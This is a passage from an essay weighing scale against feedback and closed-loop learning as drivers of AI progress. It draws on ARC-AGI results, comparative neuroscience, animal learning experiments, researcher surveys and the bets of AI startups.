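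That conclusion was out of date by the end of the year. In 2025, the best entry in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, which limits hardware and allows no internet access, scored 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in December 2026, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25 percent.

The puzzles have built-in feedback, which may be one reason for the fast progress. A program that doesn't reproduce the example grids must be wrong, so a solver can propose a program, run it, see where it fails and revise it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this a refinement loop. The organisers even wrote that "refinement is intelligence" when they announced the 2025 winners (ARC Prize, 2025).

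*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. Several agents write and test programs separately, then another agent examines their solutions and revises the answers. They run on a compressed language model with 176 billion parameters. The system scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, and Frieder credits "many complementary design, inference and training choices" rather than any single component. This is close to the joint view, but the choices include compression and faster processing as well as feedback, and many small gains that add up could produce the same result.

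A program with no neural network can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents one that searches for short programs consistent with the examples. It scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the competition leaderboard, more than either achieved alone. The combined score may be higher only because the two solve different puzzles, not because either makes the other more effective.

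### The Tiny Recursive Model

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau presented in *Less is More* (2025), is the most striking evidence in this series against parameter count as the main source of AI progress. It has about 7 million parameters and scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek-R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters but scored 15.8 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

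The model is a network of only two layers that it uses again and again. The network receives the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes six times, then revises the answer. It goes through this cycle three times in each of up to 16 rounds, so a puzzle can take

(6 + 1) × 3 × 16 = 336 passes

through the same two layers. Like the looped language models, it replaces parameters with repeated computation and has no closed loop.

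The main objection is that the model can do nothing else. It was trained on puzzles of this kind, including the example grids from the test puzzles, and it learned a separate code for each puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 had no comparable training on these puzzles and can also write programs or translate text. The comparison therefore shows how few parameters one narrow skill needs, but gives little evidence of how many general intelligence needs.

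Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* provides evidence that the repeated passes were not essential either. Vakde trained a small ordinary transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Training again included the test puzzles' examples, but not their answers, and a separate code for each puzzle. The transformer matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Training on the puzzles themselves seems to have mattered more than the model's design.

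Small models have since improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score but well below the score of Frieder's much larger system. Size may still help on the harder puzzles, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, turned the test into a closed loop. The system sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and observing what changes. The score compares the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch.

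Faisal reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2 percent in the organisers' standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent when run with its developer's software, which preserves its reasoning between moves. Such rapid progress fits the prediction, because acting in a game uses almost no resources and the system learns at once whether it has finished a level. A large stock of recorded examples probably doesn't explain the progress, since each game has its own hidden rules.

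OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent without changing the model. The standard setup had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves as the record grew, so the model had to work out the game afresh on each turn. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised older material, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

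ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a stronger model at several levels of reasoning effort, which make a two-by-two test possible:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More effort added 45.2 points in the standard setup but only 0.6 when the model kept its reasoning. The interaction is −44.6 points, and is also negative in log-odds (−1.7). Memory and test-time compute were substitutes here, because a model that keeps its reasoning doesn't need to redo it.

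The parameters stayed the same and the system acted in a closed loop in every case, so neither explains the difference. The amount of internal state the system carried from one action to the next did change. The closed loop was of limited use when the system kept losing track of what had happened in the game.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further by requiring the model to build an explicit world model. The model first identifies which squares form objects and which properties matter. Then it writes the rules of the game as a program, tests that program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, it revises the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games this way, compared with 13.33 percent in the standard setup.

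Of all the results on the series, this one comes closest to supporting the joint view, because the method improves representation, prediction and the use of feedback within a closed loop without changing any parameters. Zeng and colleagues changed these together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. They also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which raises the total.

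GPT-6 Astra built something similar without being told to. According to ARC Prize, it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans, and wrote a separate set of tools for each game when it could run code. When its reasoning was kept between moves, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. The organisers had expected people to keep their advantage in learning from little experience.

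They do not call Astra an AGI, however, and point out that the test is much simpler than the real world. The games are fully predictable, and each has a fixed goal. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with new ideas, according to Faisal. Progress on it should be slower if systems advanced quickly on the earlier versions because results were easy to check.

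### Does one weak ability limit the whole?

A test that covers one ability can't show whether a system has all the abilities it needs. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which Khoja helped to write, therefore scores ten abilities based on research into human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts equally:

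AGI score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 57 percent for GPT-5. Both models scored zero on storing long-term memories, because their parameters do not change after training.

The paper also suggests that a system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link", but the score it uses is an average. If the weakest ability set the score, both models would have scored zero. Yet GPT-5 was plainly more capable, so one missing ability did not prevent overall progress.

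One weak ability can still prevent a system from doing a particular job. Someone solving an exam problem doesn't need to remember last month, but an assistant who has to learn an employer's habits does. The weakest-factor form may therefore describe single jobs, while an average describes broad usefulness. Full generality is a stricter standard than either model's score suggests, since a system with nine perfect abilities and one missing would score 90 percent but couldn't do any job that depends on the tenth.

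Some of the weaknesses that Khoja and Hiscott listed in October 2025 have since shrunk. They noted that models remained below human level on ARC-AGI, and suspected poor vision more than poor reasoning. Models did worse when a puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic, and they scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual intelligence test when they received the problems as text. This is good evidence that representation can limit reasoning, because the problem and the model stayed the same. The later results on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that vision has caught up, since models receive the games as text.

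Vision was already improving quickly. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent, compared with 88.9 percent for people. But on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, the best models were barely better than chance.

Long-term memory has changed in a way not foreseen in the definition. Frieder's agents record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which they can consult after the original text has left the context window. Nobody trains the agents' parameters on the test games, although one entry switched after six hours to parameters already trained by reinforcement learning. Khoja and Hiscott dismissed such methods as a "capability contortion" that would not work over weeks or months, and expected models to need a breakthrough in continual learning. Frieder's run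 on the games lasted nine hours, so it doesn't show whether notes are enough for a year-long job.

The profile also leaves out the ability that TASTE is meant to measure. The profile's ten abilities all come from a tradition of testing people on questions with right answers, so a model could score highly on every one and still be poor at deciding which project is worth a year's work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the business researcher Ethan Mollick calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities remain very uneven.

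## Evidence from brains and animal behaviour

Supporters of the scale view and of the joint view both appeal to biology. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, which suggests that size matters. But experiments suggest that young animals learn little from seeing the world unless they also move through it. This evidence doesn't depend on benchmarks or on what companies choose to disclose. However, nobody can enlarge an animal's brain while keeping the rest of its biology and upbringing the same, so isolating the effect of size is even harder in animals than in AI models.

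### The scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a fast way to count the cells in a brain. She explained to Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, that her laboratory dissolves preserved tissue into a "soup", stains the cell nuclei and counts them in samples under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so the count gives the number of cells. By this method, the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that is central to planning and language.

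These numbers are roughly what one would expect of a very large primate brain. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the usual primate mass for its number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel's group estimated that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons get larger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012) presents this argument, and in *The human advantage* (2016), Herculano-Houzel attributes human abilities to having the most cortical neurons of any species.

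Gwern used the idea as an analogy in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, arguing that powerful neural networks are similarly scaled-up versions of weak ones. Gwern attributed a similar belief to DeepMind, that going from a system as intelligent as a rat to a human-level one would take more of the same.

However, the primate rule itself reflects a difference in brain structure. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a brain built on the rodent rule with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kilograms. A better design made more neurons practical, so primate evolution is partly evidence that design and size complement each other.

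### Elephants, whales, birds and bees

Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence, as the counts for other animals show. For birds, the last column gives neurons in the pallium, the region that corresponds most closely to the mammalian cortex.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
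| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Honeybee | about 1 mg | about 1 million | no cortex |

Herculano-Houzel's group had proposed that intelligence depends on the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. They predicted that an elephant would have fewer neurons than a human, but in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found three times as many, 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum. They then restricted the hypothesis to the cortex. This is reasonable, since an elephant may need an unusual cerebellum to control its trunk, but they made the change after seeing the result, and they had counted the neurons of only one elephant.

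The long-finned pilot whale is also a problem for the narrower hypothesis. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that it has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, or roughly twice the human number. They used a different method, counting cells in thin slices, and the choice of method can affect the count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion, and within each study some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The total for the whole human brain is also uncertain. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts it between 61 and 99 billion. These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between humans and the elephant, and they can't easily explain the pilot whale's higher count either.

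Brain size doesn't reliably predict cognitive ability, even after adjusting for body size. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that capuchin monkeys have larger brains relative to their bodies than gorillas do, but lower cognitive ability.

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found in 2016 that parrots and songbirds pack neurons much more densely than mammals do. The macaw, for example, has slightly more neurons in its pallium than the macaque has in its cortex. Some parrots and crows use tools or solve problems about as well as monkeys do, with far smaller brains. These findings are evidence against brain volume as a measure of ability, but they support neuron count.

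Honeybees more directly challenge the idea that ability depends mainly on neuron count. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees to fly into a Y-shaped maze past a coloured sign, then choose the arm with the same colour to find sugar water. The same bees also matched striped patterns they had never seen in training, and other bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. They had apparently learned the relation "same" rather than a list of rewarded colours. A honeybee's million neurons are therefore enough to learn at least one abstract relation. But like the Tiny Recursive Model's success at puzzles, this result covers only one skill, so it is weak evidence of how many neurons an animal needs for a wide range of skills.

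### What evolved along with size

Comparing species is like comparing AI models released years apart, because in both cases many things changed at once. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes how the number and variety of cortical areas grew along with the number of neurons. Muehlhauser cites an analysis by Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo of how brain structure varies among primates. The component that closely followed brain size accounted for only 25.8 percent of the variation. Herculano-Houzel sees no conflict with her own results, since parts of the brain can grow at different rates while each keeps the usual primate relation between mass and number of neurons.

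Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain grew disproportionately. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. But Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes a study by Herculano-Houzel and others that found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons. The first comparison measures tissue and the second counts cells, so both could be right.

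Human ancestors also began to cook, which Herculano-Houzel argues provided the energy for a larger brain. Longer childhoods and language gave that brain more to learn from, and *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* treats such changes as cycles that reinforced one another. In AI terms, parameters, architecture, data and energy all increased or improved together. No surviving species shows what a human-sized brain would achieve without the other changes.

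### Kittens that could see but not steer

Researchers can study closed loops by running experiments instead of comparing species. *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (Held and Hein, 1963) describes the best-known example. Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, then put them in pairs in a small carousel with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked in a harness, and its movements were passed through a bar to a basket that carried the other. Both kittens therefore saw much the same scenes, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

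Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge across a sheet of glass, with a surface just below the glass on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked always stepped down on the shallow side, while those that had ridden chose the deep side about half the time. But after two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the kittens that had ridden also chose the shallow side.

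The design comes close to changing the loop while holding the visual data fixed, but it also changed how much reason the kittens had to pay attention. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a later experiment in which some kittens watched toy cars race round a track and others could move their cart by lifting their heads. Neither group could walk about, yet both learned to avoid the drop. The kittens that watched the cars had no control over what moved in front of them, so kittens apparently don't need to control their own travel to learn this. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) notes that all these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, which is also a closed loop.

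Held's colleagues also ran a version in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later avoided the drop when using the eye they had walked with, but not when using the other. A general fear of moving can't explain this difference within the same animal, but a lack of attention while riding still could.

Results with people are also mixed. Held's group gave adults prism glasses that shifted the view sideways. Those who walked around learned to correct for the shift, while those in a wheelchair did not, even when they steered it themselves. Several later studies found that people could adapt without active movement, and by the 1970s most researchers had concluded that such movement helps but isn't essential.

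*The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a study in which children aged 4 to 6 either walked or rode in a wheelchair around a room with objects in it, and either chose the route or followed an adult's choice. Those who chose the route were best at finding the objects again, whether they had walked or ridden, so the useful part of the loop for this task was making decisions.

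Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to make the active and passive conditions as similar as possible. They sat 35 pairs of blindfolded adults on opposite sides of a box, each person holding a device that vibrated according to the distance of an object. A bar joined the devices, so when one person moved theirs, the other's hand made the same movement and felt the same vibrations. Both judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment gave no evidence that those in control perceived better, though several participants said they had relied on strategies other than perceiving space. It also tested adults making a simple judgement, not young animals learning to see.

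Lacking one kind of closed loop need not prevent understanding. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains why people born without arms are useful for testing whether thinking about actions requires having performed them. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that five such people recognised and anticipated other people's arm movements as well as anyone else, though they had spent their lives acting in other ways.

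### Prediction errors in the brain

Newer experiments measure how the loop between movement and vision shapes the brain. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, raised mice in virtual reality. For some, the scene moved as they ran, and for others it moved at random. Only the first group developed normal visual cortex responses to brief mismatches between the scene and their running. Froese and Ortiz-Garin object to experiments of this kind because random motion removes both the mouse's control over the scene and any consistent pattern it could learn.

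Widmer, O'Toole and colleagues (2022), in *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, kept the loop intact and blocked learning instead. They removed a receptor that neurons need to strengthen their connections. In mice that lost the receptor before first seeing anything, neurons responded to mismatches about as weakly as in mice raised without the loop, and the mice were later worse at learning a visual skill. Removing the receptor in adults left these responses intact. Blocking learning early thus had about the same effect as removing the loop, as the weakest-factor form predicts. This is some of the clearest biological support for the joint view, although the comparison is across separate experiments and concerns neural responses, not general ability.

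People show similar responses. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects*, Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller (2026) had volunteers walk through a virtual corridor and froze the view for half a second at random moments. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a strong response to the freezes, and one volunteer reported that the world "suddenly flew forward". The response was much smaller when seated volunteers watched a recording with the same freezes. The brain evidently predicts how its own movements will change what it sees.

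Dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release, appears to carry a similar signal about reward. Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if the juice then failed to arrive, they fell briefly silent. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches temporal-difference learning, a method that Sutton had developed for machines:

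δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the reward the animal expects from now on, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 1 and a drop of juice is worth 1, an unexpected drop gives an error δ of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After learning, the light raises V to 1, so the drop gives an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a missing drop gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed in 2013 that the dopamine signal can cause learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an older one already predicts the reward, but they did learn about it when the researchers activated dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. The interpretation is open to dispute. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dopamine activity in mice fits better with a backward search for the causes of important events than with prediction errors. Dopamine is not the only such signal. According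 to *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, a small group of brainstem cells sends error signals to much of the mouse cortex, and stimulating its fibres for minutes produced changes that normally take days of training.

If the standard account of dopamine is right, prediction and feedback are closely linked in the brain, since an animal can learn a lot or nothing from the same reward depending on what it expected. But this doesn't show that better predictors gain more from feedback. An animal that already predicts every reward has no prediction error to learn from, just as a language model learns nothing from a problem it solves on every attempt.

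### Feedback at several scales

In *Collective intelligence*, Patrick McMillen and Michael Levin (2024) extend the idea of feedback beyond the brain. They propose that cells, tissues, organs, whole animals and groups of animals solve problems at their own scale, and that each level influences what its parts do. Levin's laboratory had earlier found that tadpoles with misplaced eyes and jaws still grow into frogs with largely normal faces. The organs move by unusual routes and stop near the right positions, which suggests that the tissue corrects errors in its shape.

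This is a conceptual proposal, not an experiment on intelligence. Like Shen's appeal to living systems that keep themselves within a target range, it suggests that a system might benefit from correction at several levels. To test that in AI, researchers would need to compare a system corrected at several levels with one that receives the same amount of feedback at a single level.

### Why a synapse is not a parameter

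People who compare brains with neural networks often treat each synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, as a parameter. Both affect how strongly one unit influences another, and learning changes both. But a parameter is one number that stays fixed while a trained model is in use, whereas a synapse can strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second. A synapse therefore also serves some of the same functions as a network's temporary internal state.

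Comparing a brain's synapse count with a model's parameter count can overstate or understate the brain's capacity. A transformer applies the same parameters to every token, while a synapse works in only one place, so a brain may need many copies of a connection that a transformer stores once. But a single neuron can do far more than a single unit in an artificial network. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) needed a network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron.

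Gwern called the AI systems of 2020 "insect-brain-sized", which shows how loose such comparisons are. By a common estimate, a honeybee has about a billion synapses. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 175 times as many, and could write essays, but it couldn't navigate to a flower as a honeybee does.

Neuron counts are even less comparable to parameter counts. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that the number of synapses in different species was still an open question. Elephants have about a third as many cortical neurons as humans, but those neurons are much larger. If each had 2.9 times as many synapses as a human one, the two cortices would have the same total. The finding that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain is therefore evidence about neuron counts, and can't confirm the parameter view even by analogy.

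### Children and the amount of language they hear

Children learn to speak from far less language than large language models are trained on. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. One hundred million words is roughly 130 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on more than 2,000 times as many tokens, and Llama 3.1 on about 120,000 times as many.

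This gap shows that much greater data efficiency is possible. Critics of scaling also cite it as evidence that large models learn in the wrong way, but it doesn't show that size is unimportant. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments larger models needed less text to reach the same loss. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, receive replies to what they say, and inherit a brain that evolution has shaped. Any of these could explain the gap, so supporters of all three views can cite it as evidence.

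### From animals to machines

Animals provide good evidence against claims that something is necessary for intelligence in general. For example, bees can learn the relation "same", which refutes the claim that abstract relations require billions of neurons. Animals provide much weaker evidence that a machine needs what an animal needs, because engineers can supply information in ways that evolution could not. A robot, unlike a kitten, can learn from recordings of others' experience.

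The inference from brains to AI is stronger when the same method works in both. Programs trained with temporal-difference learning reached expert level at backgammon before anyone had linked the method to dopamine. Held and Hein's result does not yet have similar support from machines. It gives robotics researchers a reason to compare training with and without control, but V-JEPA 2 learned to move a cup without controlling a robot during training.

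## Expert surveys and research bets

Researchers' opinions about what drives AI progress are weaker evidence than experiments. Most experts judge from the same public results as everyone else, and many have money or a career that depends on the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to tell whose probabilities to trust. Researchers' opinions still matter because they determine which ideas get tested.

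### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report published in March 2025. It asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76 percent of those who answered thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Because the question was only about AGI, respondents could doubt that scaling would lead there and still expect it to keep producing much better models. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* interpreted the result more broadly, as a judgement that the industry was spending money on a dead end.

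The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, so people who train the largest models probably had little influence on the results. Academics also have a stake in the answer, because few can afford to train such models and their ideas would matter less if scale were enough.

Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on embodied AI, where the report warns of self-selection. If 31 percent, or about 147 people, also answered the questions on AGI, the margin of sampling error would be about 7 percentage points. That would still leave a clear majority, but the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't.

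People can doubt the scale view without accepting the joint view. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and facts. That now looks doubtful, given how much original mathematics language models have produced from single prompts. On embodied AI, 75 percent agreed that embodiment is important for future research, but only 20 percent considered robotics essential to it.

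"Current approaches" have also changed since the AAAI panel worked, between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. According to The Decoder, the panel's report found that AI systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously, lacked structured memory of past events, and had gaps in causal reasoning and real-world interaction. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning and let models use tools, keep notes and work on computers for long sessions. If these additions count as scaling, the respondents were answering a different question from the one people would ask today. Otherwise, they may have been right that scaling needed to be combined with other methods.

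### Newer surveys and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a one in four chance of 2039 or earlier. Experts who agree on a date can still disagree about what will produce AGI.

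The same experts forecast METR's time horizon at 80 percent reliability. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original estimate rather than its faster estimate for recent models. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

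Wording can move such answers by decades. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year earlier. When they asked the similar-sounding question of when every occupation would be fully automated, the 2023 forecast was 2116. A question about whether "scaling" will produce "AGI" uses two terms that respondents can interpret differently.

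More recently, a 12-person panel convened by Stanford University assessed scaling. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarises its view that more compute and data drove the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is running short and compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to matter more from now on. Its view isn't fully independent of the AAAI report, because its chair, Michael Wooldridge, sat on the AAAI panel and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI. Kaplan's disclosure also suggests that better algorithms had already overtaken compute at one leading company, Anthropic.

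### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, and Sutton set out the best-known alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that models have learned nearly all they can from human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that imitating people can't produce discoveries people haven't made. The agents they propose would learn over months or years, act directly on their surroundings, and plan by predicting the consequences of their actions. Rewards would come from measured results instead of people's opinions of an answer. For example, a health assistant would earn reward when its user's sleep and resting heart rate improved.

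Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A closed loop can therefore achieve a lot with a small amount of human data, though AlphaProof also used a great deal of computation and worked in a field where checking is perfect. A year later, language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard, so a formal checker was not required to reach that level.

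Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised over $1 billion in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The company has no product, so its value rests largely on his argument being right. The best precedent is his earlier program AlphaZero, which beat the leading chess program Stockfish without studying any human games. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which most of the tasks Silver and Sutton have in mind lack.

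Sutton and Khurram Javed's Oak Lab argues for continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters while in use. Sutton reasons that the world is much larger than any agent, so training can never prepare the agent for everything it will meet. In OaK, a design he presented in 2025, every component learns all the time. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the task of producing that feature, learns how to do it, learns to predict what happens when it does, and plans with those predictions. Few proposals come closer to the strong joint view, since representation, prediction, feedback and the closed loop all improve through one another.

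Ordinary training methods make continual learning hard. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented the decline. The experiment shows that a network can lose its ability to learn and that this loss can be prevented at small scale, but not that a continual learner would overtake a large model that keeps notes. Nobody had built the complete OaK design when Sutton presented it.

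### World models and other startups

LeCun left Meta in 2025, having said that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up" large language models (Fortune, 2025). His company, AMI Labs, is working on world models. Transformer divides his programme into two bets, one on a system that learns how the world works by observing it and another on a system that acts and learns from the consequences. V-JEPA 2 supports the first much more than the second, because it planned a robot's movements without learning from any actions of its own.

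Other startups are making related bets, with these sums reported by Transformer:

| Company | Main bet | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models that predict the effects of actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models that generate worlds | $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | General-purpose world models | $310 million |
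| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

World models will probably need scale too. Cameron compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, the much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, and improving them will take far more data. The most useful data is first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. World Labs concedes that such models, including its own, generate what a viewer would see rather than what is there, so a city that looks right from above stops being coherent when someone tries to drive through it.

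Cao objects to scaling for a different reason: he believes that a system needs a changing graph of concepts to invent anything truly new. He compares a language model to a net that more data and parameters can make denser but never free of holes. In an early demonstration, his company's platform proposed a structure like a butterfly's wing for a sheet that had to be strong, flexible and light. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, and its proposal looked similar to them, though they aren't engineers. The comparison suggests that the platform's symbolic part may not have been necessary.

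The startups in the table have together raised a little over $3.3 billion, while Fortune puts spending on hardware and the energy to run it in the hundreds of billions. This ratio is a poor measure of what investors believe, because a data centre costs more than a research group and an investor can sensibly back an idea that will probably fail. If a $1 billion stake would be worth $100 billion on success, a 1 percent chance of success is enough to break even on average.

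### Laboratories that do both

The largest laboratories keep scaling while they add reinforcement learning and look for new ideas. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 percent. In *AGI, ASI, A*I*, he says about half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. The same collection quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that "it's hard to know what we need".

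These companies have a commercial reason to sound confident about AGI because, as Fortune points out, confident predictions help justify their spending. Whoever owns the most computers also benefits when people believe in scale, and a startup that claims to have a missing idea benefits when people believe one is needed. Hassabis's even odds are a little more informative than most such statements, since a company that has spent heavily on scaling gains little by admitting that it may not be enough.

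### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider what might follow human-level AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include its co-founder Shane Legg and Hutter, who proposed AIXI. They describe four routes to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they characterise as a system more capable than large human organisations:

1. Scaling up AGI with more compute.
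2. A shift to a new AI paradigm.
3. Large collectives of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any member.
4. Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The routes can operate at the same time. For scaling, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends, in computing power per dollar, investment and algorithmic efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

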